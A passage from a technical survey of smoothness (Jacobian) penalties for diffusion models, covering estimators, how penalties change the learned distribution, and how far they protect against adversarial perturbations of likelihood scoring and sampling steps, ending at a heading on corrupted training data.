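$$Jv \approx \frac{f(x+a v)-f(x)}{a} ,$$

with $a$ a small step length. It takes two ordinary evaluations of the network and avoids taking the derivative of a derivative. If the step is too short, rounding errors dominate. If it is too long, the result is an average slope over some distance and no longer the slope at $x$. For a defence that is not entirely a drawback, because a longer step can pick up a steep zone near a training point that the derivative at the point would miss.

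With random noise in place of a fixed direction, the difference estimates the Frobenius norm directly:

$$\|J\|_F^2 \approx \frac{1}{\rho^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\zeta)-f(x)\|^2 , \qquad \zeta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\rho^2 I) .$$

Scarvelis and Solomon show that the approximation becomes accurate as $\rho$ shrinks, and they find that one draw per step is enough in practice. They ultimately aim to penalise the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). For example, the nuclear norm of $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ is 4. Penalising this norm tends to drive small singular values to zero, so the network responds to input changes in only a few directions.

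Computing the nuclear norm directly would require the whole Jacobian and an expensive decomposition of it. Scarvelis and Solomon avoid both by splitting the network into a first part $h$ and a second part $g$. They prove that penalising the nuclear norm of the whole is equivalent to penalising

$$\tfrac12\left(\|J_h\|_F^2+\|J_g\|_F^2\right) ,$$

provided that training is free to choose the two parts. If both parts have Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt3,1)$, the expression is $\tfrac12(4+4)=4$, the nuclear norm. If $h$ does all the stretching and $g$ none, it is $\tfrac12(10+2)=6$, so training favours the balanced split. With the noise estimate above and a single draw, the penalty costs one extra evaluation of each part. Scarvelis and Solomon used it to train an image denoiser on noisy pictures alone, and on ImageNet photographs it came within 0.34 decibels of a denoiser trained with clean targets.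 *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) considers the same substitution for classifiers.

A nuclear-norm penalty encourages a network to be sensitive to changes in only a few input directions. This suits a denoiser, which should ignore noise. Applied to the score, however, the penalty would conflict with the training loss in most directions, because the score changes fastest in the directions where clean images do not vary.

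### Why added noise acts as a penalty

A developer can get a Frobenius penalty without computing any norm, simply by adding extra noise to the network's input and leaving the target alone. Let $y$ be the target and $\zeta$ the extra noise, with mean 0 and variance $\rho^2$ in every entry. For small noise $f(x+\zeta)\approx f(x)+J\zeta$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\|f(x+\zeta)-y\|^2 \approx \|f(x)-y\|^2 + 2\,(f(x)-y)^\top J\,\mathbb{E}[\zeta] + \mathbb{E}\|J\zeta\|^2 .$$

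The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The last term is Hutchinson's estimator with a probe of size $\rho$, so it equals $\rho^2\|J\|_F^2$. In the two-input example, noise with $\rho=0.1$ adds $0.01\times10=0.1$ to the loss.

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, use this derivation to connect added noise, which they call jittering, with Jacobian penalties. The derivation is exact for a linear network. A nonlinear network adds another term of order $\rho^2$, proportional to the prediction error, which averages to zero once the network predicts the average target for each input. Scarvelis and Solomon trace the connection between noise and Jacobian penalties to papers by Webb in 1994 and Bishop in 1995.

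Diffusion training already adds noise, which makes "leaving the target alone" ambiguous. The target could be the clean image or the noise $\epsilon$ that the program drew first. With the clean image as the target, the extra noise penalises the denoiser's Jacobian. With the original $\epsilon$ as the target, it penalises the Jacobian of the noise prediction. For Gaussian data the best network is linear, and its slopes follow exactly. At $\sigma=0.1$, with extra noise $\rho=0.1$ and $\alpha_t=1$, they are:

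| Training | Denoiser, data vary (variance 1) | Denoiser, data do not vary | Noise prediction, data vary | Noise prediction, data do not vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra noise | 0.990 | 0 | 0.099 | 10 |
| Extra noise, clean image as target | 0.980 | 0 | 0.196 | 10 |
| Extra noise, original noise as target | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.098 | 5 |

In the last row, smoothing has made the noise prediction half as steep in directions where the data do not vary. The denoiser used to remove all the noise in those directions and now lets half of it through. A developer training a noise-prediction network can avoid this problem by also adding $\zeta/\sigma$ to the target. The network then has to predict all the noise in its input, which amounts to keeping the clean image as the target.

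*Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) adds a second Gaussian noise vector during training, with the same strength setting at every noise level, to imitate the errors a sampler accumulates. Perturbing the input while leaving the noise target unchanged smooths the noise prediction. Graikos and colleagues use the clean image as the target and add the loss at the perturbed input to the ordinary loss, so their random perturbations smooth the denoiser.

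They also show that perturbing the inputs can have the opposite effect. If the program shifts the input in the direction from the network's estimate to the true clean image, the network can lower its loss by letting its output follow the shift, which makes its Jacobian larger. The middle term in the derivation no longer vanishes, because this perturbation depends on the error.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

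A consistency penalty such as $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2$ compares the network's outputs at an input and at a perturbed copy. If $\delta$ is random, this is the Frobenius estimate again. If the program searches for the most damaging $\delta$ of length at most $r$, the penalty is approximately $r^2\|J\|_2^2$, which penalises the spectral norm.

The search closely resembles power iteration. The gradient of $\|J\delta\|^2$ with respect to $\delta$ is $2J^\top J\delta$, so PGD on this term moves the perturbation in the same direction as a round of power iteration. Unlike power iteration, PGD evaluates the actual network at a finite distance from the training point, so it can respond to the network's curvature.

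Briglia and colleagues train noise-prediction networks in this way. At each step the program does the following:

1. It draws a clean image, a noise level and noise $\epsilon$, and forms the noisy image $x_t$.
2. It draws a random perturbation $\delta$, measured in units of the noise level, within a per-pixel range that depends on the noise level and is itself partly random.
3. It computes the gradient of the squared change in the noise prediction, takes one step along the gradient's sign, and clips the result to the allowed range.
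4. It updates the weights using the loss

$$\|\hat\epsilon(x_t)-\epsilon\|^2+\lambda_t\,\|\hat\epsilon(x_t+\sigma_t\delta)-\hat\epsilon(x_t)-\delta\|^2 .$$

The final $-\delta$ is essential. Briglia and colleagues first tried the penalty without it, as is usual for classifiers, which asks the noise prediction to stay the same when the input changes. On CIFAR-10 the resulting model had an FID of 356.9, which means that its pictures were useless. With the extra term, the noise prediction should rise by exactly the noise that the program added. They call this equivariance. Substituting the conversion formula for the denoiser turns the penalty into

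$$\lambda_t\,\frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\|\hat{x}_0(x_t+\sigma_t\delta)-\hat{x}_0(x_t)\|^2 ,$$

so what the penalty really holds still is the denoiser.

Their search does not perfectly match this penalty. Step 3 maximises the change in the noise prediction, which is naturally largest in directions where clean data do not vary, and an ideal denoiser incurs no penalty in those directions. A search that maximised the penalty itself would concentrate on real violations. They also offer a version that takes less computation because it skips the search and uses the random perturbation from step 2.

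### Which noise levels, what weight, and whether to use a penalty at all

An unweighted penalty on the score acts almost entirely at low noise. In directions where the data do not vary, the squared slope of the score is $1/\sigma^4$, which is a hundred million times larger at $\sigma=0.01$ than at $\sigma=1$. Niemann and colleagues did not correct for this and found the strongest effects at the lowest noise levels, where the penalised network's output barely changed when single pixels changed. Yeats and colleagues recommend raising the minimum noise variance, for example to 0.01, when training a full diffusion model with their penalty.

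Multiplying the squared Jacobian by $\sigma^4$ would put all noise levels on the same scale. It would also roughly match the rate at which the slope limit in the theorem by Bonis and colleagues loosens as the noise falls. It would still matter whether the penalty applies to the score or the denoiser. When $\alpha_t=1$, $\sigma^2$ times the score's Jacobian is the denoiser's Jacobian minus the identity. The rescaled score penalty therefore pulls the denoiser towards a slope of 1, where it returns the noisy image unchanged, while a penalty on the denoiser pulls it towards a slope of 0.

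Weights from different papers are hard to compare. Niemann and colleagues divide their penalty by the number of pixels, whereas Yeats and colleagues multiply by it, so on CIFAR-10 their $\gamma$ of 0.0001 gives the squared spectral norm a weight of about 0.31. Briglia and colleagues chose a global weight of 0.3 and saw over-smoothed images at 0.5. Krainovic and colleagues have the most principled procedure for a defence. They pick an attack size, train networks with several amounts of added noise, and keep the amount that gives the smallest error under attack on validation images. For denoising, the best amounts were close to those their theory predicts.

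Tuning for image quality can lead to a different choice of weight than tuning for robustness. When Graikos and colleagues gave their random perturbations a weight of 0.1, image quality improved, but the ten largest eigenvalues of the denoiser's Jacobian stayed about the same. A weight of 1 over-constrained the network. The smaller weight suppressed weak responses to irrelevant noise but barely changed the steepest directions, which are the ones an attacker would use.

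No penalty sets a firm limit on steepness. A developer who needs one can instead constrain the weights so that no layer can stretch its input by more than a set factor. Penalising large weights is a poor substitute. Krainovic and colleagues point out that this is the same as penalising the Jacobian for a linear network, but in their experiments with real denoising networks it produced models that were less accurate and less robust than those trained with added noise.

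### Measured costs

In measurements on image models, a penalty with one random probe adds non-negligible overhead, although in theory it should take little compute. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* describes the overhead as virtually negligible.

| Method | Task | Time relative to standard training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty, one probe | Diffusion model, MNIST | 3.2 | Niemann and colleagues |
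| Jacobian penalty, one probe | Greyscale image denoising | 4 | Krainovic and colleagues |
| Worst-case consistency penalty | Diffusion models | 2.5 | Briglia and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, three search steps | Colour image denoising | 3.2 | Krainovic and colleagues |
| Added noise | Colour image denoising | 1.0 | Krainovic and colleagues |

In the first row, an epoch (one pass through the training set) took 19.86 seconds, compared with 6.25 without a penalty. In the second, the penalty also needed 1.4 times the memory. The consistency penalty takes less computation than either, even though it includes a search, because it uses only first derivatives. It adds one backward pass to find the perturbation and a second round of the usual forward and backward passes.

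The Jacobian estimator could probably run faster than the measured 19.86 seconds per epoch. Niemann and colleagues also tested a penalty on the squared trace of the Jacobian, which took 7.34 seconds per epoch. Both penalties use one probe and the same product $v^\top J$, so the difference in time is not due to the formulas but may be due to the implementation. The trace cannot replace the norm, however, because slopes of 3 and −3 cancel and incur no penalty.

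Adding noise requires no extra computation because it only changes the input to an evaluation the program would have made anyway. Training took 3.0 hours with or without it, compared with 9.7 hours for adversarial training. Added noise with a clean-image target is therefore the natural baseline for a defender with a large model, and a penalty that requires more computation has to resist attacks better to be worth using.

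## How does the penalty change the distribution the model learns?

Training with a smoothness penalty balances the accuracy of the network's output against its flatness. The output therefore no longer matches the score of the training data, and the sampler generates from a different distribution. This distribution is too broad if the penalty smooths the score and too narrow if it smooths the denoiser.

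### One Gaussian pixel

The effect is easiest to calculate for a one-pixel image whose clean value is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $v$. With $\alpha_t=1$, the noisy value $\tilde x$ has variance $S=v+\sigma^2$ and the true score is $-\tilde x/S$. The best penalised score is also a straight line through zero, $a\tilde x$. Suppose the penalty is $g$ times the squared slope. Leaving out constants and the factor of ½, the expected loss is

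$$S\left(a+\frac1S\right)^2 + g\,a^2 ,$$

where the first term is the squared distance from the true score. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$a=-\frac{1}{S+g} .$$

This is the score of a Gaussian with variance $S+g$. The noise contributes $\sigma^2$ of that variance, so the network behaves as if the clean data had variance $v+g$.

Now penalise the denoiser instead. Its best output is again a line, $b\tilde x$, and with a penalty of $m$ times the squared slope the expected loss is

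$$\mathbb{E}(b\tilde x-x)^2+m\,b^2 = b^2(v+\sigma^2+m)-2bv+v ,$$

which is smallest at

$$b=\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2+m} .$$

An ideal denoiser for data of variance $v'$ has slope $v'/(v'+\sigma^2)$. Setting this equal to the penalised denoiser's slope and solving for $v'$ gives an implied data variance of $v\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+m)$, which is always less than the true variance $v$.

With $v=1$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and a weight of 0.25 in both cases, the results are:

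| | No penalty | Score penalised | Denoiser penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score | −0.80 | −0.67 | −1.33 |
| Slope of the denoiser | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Implied variance of the noisy data | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Implied variance of the clean data | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Smoothing the score makes the denoiser steeper, and vice versa, because the denoiser's slope is 1 plus $\sigma^2$ times the score's slope, which is negative here. Smoothing the noise prediction broadens the distribution, as smoothing the score does, because the noise prediction is the score multiplied by $-\sigma$.

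In a larger image, a Frobenius penalty on a Gaussian model acts on each direction separately. At the same noise level and weights, the score penalty adds 0.25 to each variance, so data variances of 1, 0.01 and 0 become 1.25, 0.26 and 0.25. This barely affects overall brightness but adds static in directions where clean images do not vary. The denoiser penalty halves each variance, giving 0.5, 0.005 and 0, so it adds no static but reduces the real variation in the images.

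These figures describe what the network has learned at one noise level, but the variance of the finished samples depends on the weights at all levels. If $g$ is 0.25 at every level, the learned score is the exact score for data of variance 1.25, and the sampler produces that variance. If $m$ equals $\sigma^2$ at every level, the implied variance is 0.5 at every level, and the samples also have variance 0.5. But if $m$ stays at 0.25 while the noise falls, the implied variance approaches zero, and deterministic sampling from $\sigma=80$ to $\sigma=0.01$ produces samples with a variance of only 0.19.

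The added variance also depends on how the ordinary loss is weighted. If a developer multiplies the squared score error by $\sigma^2$ to put the noise levels on one scale but leaves the penalty unscaled, the penalty adds a variance of $g/\sigma^2$ instead of $g$, which is a hundred times as much at $\sigma=0.1$.

### The additive variance theorem

Yeats and colleagues prove a version of the score result for data that lie near a curved surface in a high-dimensional space, as natural images are often assumed to. At any point on the surface, the clean data vary in the directions that run along it, and the remaining $n_\perp$ of the $n$ directions point away from it.

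The theorem assumes that the density near the surface splits into a part along it and a part away from it, and that the second part is Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. With a penalty of $n\gamma$ times the squared spectral norm of the score's Jacobian, and with unlimited data and perfect training, the variance that the network learns away from the surface is

$$\sigma^2+\frac{n}{n_\perp}\gamma .$$

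The proof reduces to the one-pixel calculation. The score is steepest in the directions away from the surface and, by assumption, equally steep in all of them. Power iteration therefore spreads the penalty evenly over these directions, and each receives a $1/n_\perp$ share on average. Close to the surface the score is roughly linear, so each direction becomes a separate one-pixel problem with $g=n\gamma/n_\perp$. The spectral penalty does not affect the directions along the surface, because the score is less steep in them. A Frobenius penalty would add variance in those directions as well.

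Yeats and colleagues tested the formula on an isolated point in 16 dimensions, with a noise level of 0.1. Every direction leads away from a point, so $n_\perp=n$ and the predicted variance is $0.01+\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.01$, the slope should be −50, compared with −100 without the penalty. They trained separate networks with different values of $\gamma$, measured the slope along the diagonal, and found that the learned variance followed the prediction. This is the most favourable case, because noise around a single point satisfies the theorem's assumption exactly.

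They also trained full diffusion models on an eight-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 and compared the learned distributions with Gaussians of various widths. Over 20 trials, the closest match had a variance of about $1+\gamma$. The data have real variation in all eight directions, but the penalty still broadened them all because none was steeper than the others.

A less direct test is to solve the formula for $n_\perp$, using the measured slope and known values of $\gamma$ and $\sigma$. The result gives the number of dimensions in which the data vary. On a synthetic surface with 30 dimensions, these estimates had a mean squared error of 0.162, compared with 89.8 for the best of four conventional methods. The conventional methods did better on some simpler shapes. The formula could not have given such accurate counts on the 30-dimensional surface if the added variance had been far off.

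All of these tests used synthetic data. In photographs, variance falls off gradually from coarse structure to fine detail, so there is no sharp boundary between directions in which the data vary and directions in which they don't. A penalty strong enough to matter will probably treat some fine texture as noise.

### Why the true score is steep near the data

The true score has slope $-1/\sigma^2$ in directions where clean images do not vary, which is −10,000 at $\sigma=0.01$. Along such a direction, a noisy pixel typically lies a distance $\sigma$ from its clean value, and the score there has size $1/\sigma$ and points back toward the clean value.

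With a fixed penalty weight of $g=0.0001$, that slope halves to −5,000, while the slope at $\sigma=1$ changes by 0.01%. The penalty therefore mainly weakens the last steps of sampling, which should remove the remaining noise.

Some of the steepness, however, comes from the limited number of training images. The score that minimises the training loss is the score of those images with noise added, rather than that of the wider population they came from. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, show that deterministic sampling with this score leads back to the training images, except in runs that stay on the boundaries between them. A model that fitted its training loss perfectly would be useless for generating new images, so some smoothing is necessary.

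They study a penalty on the size of the score rather than on its slope. It has the advantage of an exact solution for any dataset: if the penalty is $c/\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the score, the best network outputs the unpenalised score divided by $1+c/\sigma^2$. Near a training image this gives a slope of

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma^2+c} ,$$

the same as a Jacobian penalty of weight $c$ gives at an isolated point. The sampler then stops short of the training image, at a typical distance of about $\sqrt c$ in each direction.

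Baptista and colleagues tested the penalty on 20 training points in two dimensions. With a penalty weight of $c=0.0001$, all 100 samples collapsed onto the training points, but with 0.01 or 0.1 they did not. In a larger run of 1,000 samples, most were more than 0.01 away from every training point once $c$ reached 0.01. That weight corresponds to a spread of 0.1 around each training point, so the samples differ from the training data because the model blurs the data.

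Gaps between training points also make the score steep. For points on a line, *Taking a Big Step* (2025) proves that the exact training score becomes irregular as the noise falls. It notes that if $n$ points fall at random on an interval of length $a$, the closest two are about $a/n^2$ apart. Once the noise is smaller than about half the distance between two neighbouring points, a zone of positive slope appears between them, like the one between the two modes at +1 and −1. If the population fills the whole interval evenly, these zones result from sampling alone, and smoothing them away brings the model closer to the population distribution.

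Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, finds that when training points are spaced evenly along a line, sampling with a smoothed score produces new samples that lie between the points and stay on the line. Chen also finds that neural networks can learn a score with this effect even without an explicit penalty.

Filling a gap between training examples improves the learned distribution only if real data could fall in that gap. The space between two similar photographs of the same face probably contains other plausible faces, but the space between a cat and a car does not contain plausible animals or vehicles. A Jacobian penalty depends only on how steep the network is, so it treats both gaps alike.

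The directions in which the penalty acts can also affect the shape of the learned distribution. Graikos and colleagues trained a denoiser on a two-dimensional mixture of round Gaussian clusters, penalising its response only to horizontal and vertical perturbations. The denoiser fitted the clusters with squares.

### What the denoiser's Jacobian measures

The gap between modes is a case where the clean image is uncertain, and the second-order version of Tweedie's formula ties the ideal denoiser's Jacobian to this uncertainty. Bayes' rule shows why. Given a noisy image $\tilde x$, the probability of a candidate clean image $x$ is proportional to its prior probability times $\exp(-\|\tilde x-\alpha_t x\|^2/2\sigma_t^2)$. Differentiating the logarithm of this probability with respect to $\tilde x$, and using Tweedie's formula for the normalising term, gives

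$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\,p(x\mid\tilde x)=\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,(x-\hat x_0)\,p(x\mid\tilde x) .$$

A small shift of the noisy image raises the probability of candidates that lie on that side of the current estimate and lowers the probability of those on the other side. The ideal denoiser's output $\hat x_0$ is the average of all the candidates, so its Jacobian is

$$J=\int x\,\big[\nabla_{\tilde x}\,p(x\mid\tilde x)\big]^\top dx=\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid\tilde x] .$$

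The output therefore changes most in the directions in which the plausible clean images differ. For example, if a noisy portrait does not show whether the mouth is open or closed, a slight change to the pixels around the mouth should noticeably shift the estimate from one towards the other, because those pixels are the only evidence.

Multiplying the denoiser's slope by $\sigma^2$ gives the variance that remains in the clean value once the noisy value is known. In the two-point example at $\sigma=0.2$, the slope midway between the points is 25, so the remaining variance is $25 \times 0.04 = 1$, the variance of an even choice between +1 and −1. In the Gaussian example, the slope of 0.80 corresponds to a remaining variance of 0.20. The denoiser penalty lowered that slope to 0.67, which corresponds to a variance of 0.17, so the smoothed network underestimates the uncertainty about the clean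 value.

*Spatially Adaptive Noise Injection* (2026) derives the same identity for DDPM and uses the trace of this covariance, which is the smallest mean squared error any denoiser can achieve on a given noisy image. A penalty on the denoiser's Jacobian is therefore heaviest on the images that are hardest to denoise, and it pushes the network to respond less to the little evidence those images contain. *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* (2021) shows that derivatives of the score also determine the higher moments of the possible clean images, so a smoothness penalty can distort those moments as well as the variance.

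The identity relating the denoiser's Jacobian to a covariance matrix holds only for the ideal denoiser. Graikos and colleagues point out that a trained network's Jacobian is not perfectly symmetric and can have negative eigenvalues. A covariance matrix is always symmetric and never has negative eigenvalues, so these departures must be errors of the network. A defender could in principle penalise only the asymmetric part, which would not change an ideal denoiser. The usual norm penalties apply to the whole Jacobian, so they reduce the real uncertainty it represents along with the errors.

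### Why noise predictions must follow the perturbation

The equivariance condition of Briglia and colleagues is equivalent to requiring the predicted clean image, $\hat x_0=(x_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$, to stay the same when $\sigma_t\delta$ is added to the input. The noise prediction must then rise by $\delta$, so that the two changes cancel.

Plain invariance requires $\hat\epsilon(x_t+\sigma_t\delta)=\hat\epsilon(x_t)$. Because the noise estimate doesn't change to cancel the perturbation, the predicted clean image moves by $\sigma_t\delta/\alpha_t$, so the network treats the whole perturbation as part of the image. Training noise enters the network in the same way, so a network that learns to ignore the perturbation also underestimates the noise and leaves some of it in the image.

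The Gaussian example shows how quickly this adds up over a sampling run. Let the perturbation be random, with standard deviation $d$ in each pixel, and let $q=\lambda_t d^2$ be the same at every noise level. In a direction where clean images do not vary, the invariance penalty reduces the slope of the noise prediction from $1/\sigma$ to $1/(\sigma(1+q))$. Static then shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^{1/(1+q)}$ during deterministic sampling, when it should shrink in proportion to $\sigma$. The equivariance penalty leaves these directions alone but divides the variance of the others by $1+q$. For a run from $\sigma=80$ to $\sigma=0.01$ with $\alpha_t=1$:

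| Strength $q$ | Invariance: standard deviation of leftover static | Equivariance: variance where clean data have variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

At a strength of 1, the invariance penalty leaves nearly as much noise in the samples as there is variation in the data, whereas the equivariance penalty gives clean samples from a distribution with half the variance of the data. Briglia and colleagues vary both the perturbation range and the penalty weight with the noise level, so the table illustrates the mechanism but does not predict their results.

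Their experiments are consistent with it, though. On points that lie on a tilted plane in three dimensions, the model trained for invariance generated points off the plane. They also built synthetic images from butterfly photographs that vary in only 25 of 3,072 directions. Invariance weights of 0.3 and 0.03 both kept the model from learning the distribution properly, and the model came closer only as the weight fell. The data never vary in the other 3,047 directions, so even a little noise in each one adds up to move a sample far from the data. This probably also explains the useless CIFAR-10 images from their invariance model.

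The equivariance penalty produced the opposite bias. Briglia and colleagues report that it reduced the variance of the generated data without making the model drop whole modes, and that images could lose fine detail along with high-frequency noise. On clean bedroom photographs, they observed less variety and smoother surfaces. The Gaussian calculation predicts this for any penalty on the denoiser, so correcting the invariance penalty replaced a severe bias with a milder one.

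### A different singularity, in time

A score network also takes the time step $t$ as an input, and it can be steep in $t$ without being steep in the image. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models*, found that noise-prediction networks become steep in $t$ near $t=0$, the end of sampling. The ideal noise prediction is $-\sigma_t$ times the score. Under the usual schedules, $\sigma_t$ grows like the square root of $t$ near $t=0$, where the square root is infinitely steep, so the noise prediction has to change infinitely fast with $t$ there even if the score changes smoothly.

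For Gaussian data with variance 1, the ideal noise prediction can be steep in time while being nearly flat in the image. When $\alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1$, the noisy data also have variance 1 at every step, so the score is always $-x$ and the ideal noise prediction is $\sigma_t x$. As $\sigma_t$ goes to zero, so does the slope with respect to the image, which is $\sigma_t$, while the slope with respect to time, $x\,d\sigma_t/dt$, goes to infinity. A penalty on the image Jacobian would not reduce the steepness in time, but an attacker who perturbs the image cannot exploit that steepness directly, because the sampler sets the time step.

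Yang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the score stays finite as the noise vanishes. This assumption fails around isolated images or a thin surface, so the two kinds of steepness can occur together there.

Their remedy is to give neighbouring time steps the same label. In a model with 1,000 steps, they divide the first 100 into five groups of 20, and the network receives the first step of each group as its time input for the whole group. The amount of noise in the image still changes at every step. Within a group the network's output cannot vary with time, and the remaining changes happen in jumps between groups. The method needs no extra computation. Using one label for several noise levels introduces an error, but they prove that this error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the group length.

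On FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels, shared labels lowered the FID over 10,000 samples from 9.50 to 6.62. Yang and colleagues also tried a smoothness penalty on the time derivative, which required twice the computation and lowered the FID only to 9.18. On CelebA-HQ, another face dataset, the FID was 8.05 with neither method, 7.97 with the penalty and 6.99 with shared labels. The penalty lowered the Lipschitz constant in time, but by much less than sharing did. Image quality deteriorated with only two groups, where each label had to cover too many noise levels. With 100 groups, nothing is shared and the original problem returns.

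A larger network reached an FID of 4.22 over 50,000 samples with shared labels and 6.88 without them. The gains were also large for fast samplers, which take long steps and so depend more on smoothness in time. FID fell from 24.48 to 13.52 with a third-order solver that evaluates the network 50 times. Yang and colleagues did not test the method on large text-to-image models, and they warn that forcing the time derivative to zero could be harmful there.

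Smoothing in time may also affect the model's sensitivity to changes in the image. When Yang and colleagues added small perturbations to the noisy image at step 100, the ordinary model's error in the predicted clean image was up to 42% larger than that of the model with shared labels. The perturbations were random noise, so the result does not show how either model would respond to adversarial ones.

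## Do diffusion models trained for smoothness resist attacks?

Smoothness penalties have made diffusion models harder to attack in direct tests. Yeats and colleagues measured a small gain in robustness to attacks on likelihood scoring, and Briglia and colleagues measured a large one for attacks on the intermediate states of sampling. In both cases, the penalty made the model worse when it was not under attack, and the same group designed both the defence and the attack.

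### Attacks on likelihood scoring

Yeats and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models without a penalty and with two penalty strengths, then compared their bits per dimension on clean, noisy and attacked test images. The larger perturbations have length 0.8, which is about 0.014 per value if spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, or less than four of the 256 brightness levels.

| Test images | No penalty | $\gamma=0.0001$ | $\gamma=0.0002$ |
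|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.288 | 3.387 | 3.464 |
| Random noise, length 0.2 | 3.810 | 3.776 | 3.793 |
| One PGD step, length 0.2 | 4.182 | 4.127 | 4.118 |
| Random noise, length 0.8 | 4.834 | 4.803 | 4.787 |
| 20 PGD steps, length 0.8 | 5.282 | 5.211 | 5.187 |

The stronger penalty reduces bits per dimension by 0.095 on the most heavily attacked images and increases it by 0.176 on clean images. The penalised model therefore does better on average only if more than about 65% of the images it receives are attacked this heavily.

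About half of the gain is unrelated to the attacker's search, since the penalty also lowers the bits per dimension of images with random noise of the same length by 0.047. The search adds 0.448 bits per dimension beyond random noise without the penalty and 0.400 with it, a reduction of about 11%.

Someone who uses likelihoods to spot unusual images may care more about the gap between clean and attacked images. The penalty narrows that gap by 14%, from 1.99 to 1.72. This figure is approximate because the clean averages cover 2,560 images and the attacked averages only 100. The comparison between penalty strengths is more reliable because Yeats and colleagues used the same images for each model. However, they don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

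This result is weak, given that the theory favours the penalty most in this setting. Yeats and colleagues acknowledge that more effective attacks probably exist, so the true protection could be smaller than measured.

### Attacks on the sampling steps

Briglia and colleagues compared an ordinary DDPM with a model trained using their worst-case consistency penalty. They tested both against three attacks. The simplest starts from a random perturbation and takes one step along the sign of the gradient. The other two use 20 iterations of PGD, one of them with averaged gradients. The table gives the FID for attacks on some or all of the 1,000 sampling steps.

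| Attack | Model | 250 steps | 500 steps | 750 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Ordinary | 49.8 | 131.7 | 190.4 | 243.4 |
| Single step | Penalised | 19.29 | 52.0 | 90.7 | 127.7 |
| PGD | Ordinary | 55.7 | 134.5 | 200.3 | 248.1 |
| PGD | Penalised | 22.7 | 55.8 | 98.1 | 128.6 |
| PGD, averaged gradients | Ordinary | 57.6 | 132.7 | 196.0 | 248.6 |
| PGD, averaged gradients | Penalised | 25.9 | 61.2 | 100.2 | 132.6 |

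The penalty cuts the FID by roughly half or more in every column. Briglia and colleagues judge that the penalised model still produces decent images when half of the steps are attacked, and that both models fail when three quarters are. Without an attack, however, the penalised model does worse on CIFAR-10, with an FID of 28.68 compared with 7.2 for the ordinary model.

Briglia and colleagues do not state how many images they used to compute each FID under attack, or which 250 of the 1,000 steps they attacked in the test that covers a quarter of them. The choice of steps matters because a disturbance added later leaves fewer steps to remove it. They also do not name the training set next to the attack results, but the accompanying plots of the Inception Score, another measure of image quality, have an axis that reaches 8. That fits their CIFAR-10 models but not their models trained on faces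 or bedrooms, which score about 4 or less.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the attacker's search, because one DDPM step barely changes an image. If the sampler goes from $\sigma=80$ to $\sigma=0.01$ in 1,000 steps that each shrink $\sigma$ by the same factor, each step removes about 1.8% of the noise variance. The predicted next state keeps about 98% of a disturbance in directions where clean data do not vary, and nearly all of a disturbance in directions where clean data vary.

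If $J$ is the Jacobian of that prediction, the attacker follows the gradient $2J^\top J\delta$. Because $J$ is so close to the identity, this gradient is almost proportional to the random starting perturbation $\delta$, and most of its signs match those of $\delta$. The search can be more effective where the score pushes states apart, as in the two-point example at $\sigma=0.2$, where one step enlarges a disturbance at the midpoint by 43%. It can also be more effective in the last few steps of a DDPM, which remove a larger share of the remaining noise.

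By this estimate, the attack mostly adds random noise about as strong as the sampler's own. The measurements are consistent with this, since extra searching achieves very little. When every sampling step is attacked, the ordinary model's FID is 243.4 after a single gradient step and 248.6 after 20 rounds with averaging. The two scores would also be close if a single gradient step already did all the damage the attack could do. A run with plain random noise of the same size would distinguish the two explanations, but Briglia and colleagues do not report one.

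### Why an attack seems to improve the penalised model

The penalised model has an FID of 19.29 when a quarter of its steps are attacked, which is better than its 28.68 without any attack. The PGD results of 22.7 and 25.9 are also better than 28.68. Briglia and colleagues report no unattacked FID as low as 19.29 for a penalised CIFAR-10 model, whatever the training data or number of sampling steps.

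They do not explain this. Their appendix suggests that the model's FID is worse because it removes the background noise typical of CIFAR-10 photographs. It also reports that sampling in 500 steps instead of 1,000 improves the FID of the model trained with the smoothness penalty to 24.34 and gives its images sharper details and brighter colours. Neither observation accounts for the effect of the attack.

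One possible explanation is that the attack restores some of the variation that the penalty removed. Take the Gaussian example, with clean variance $v$ and $u=\sigma^2$, and let $V$ be the variance of the samples at each noise level. For the stochastic sampler it obeys

$$\frac{dV}{du}=\frac{2V}{v+u}-c ,$$

where $c$ is 1 for the normal amount of fresh noise and 2 if an attacker doubles it. With $c=1$ the solution is $V=v+u$, as it should be. With $c=2$ the variance approaches $2(v+u)$, so the finished samples have twice the correct variance.

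The extra noise makes an ordinary model's samples worse because they already have the right variance. With a penalty that halves the variance, the extra noise may help. An attack on a quarter of the steps could bring the samples closer to the data, while heavier attacks would overshoot. If this is right, the low FID at 250 steps comes from two errors that partly cancel, too little variance and added noise, and it exaggerates how well the model resists attacks.

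### Corrupted training data

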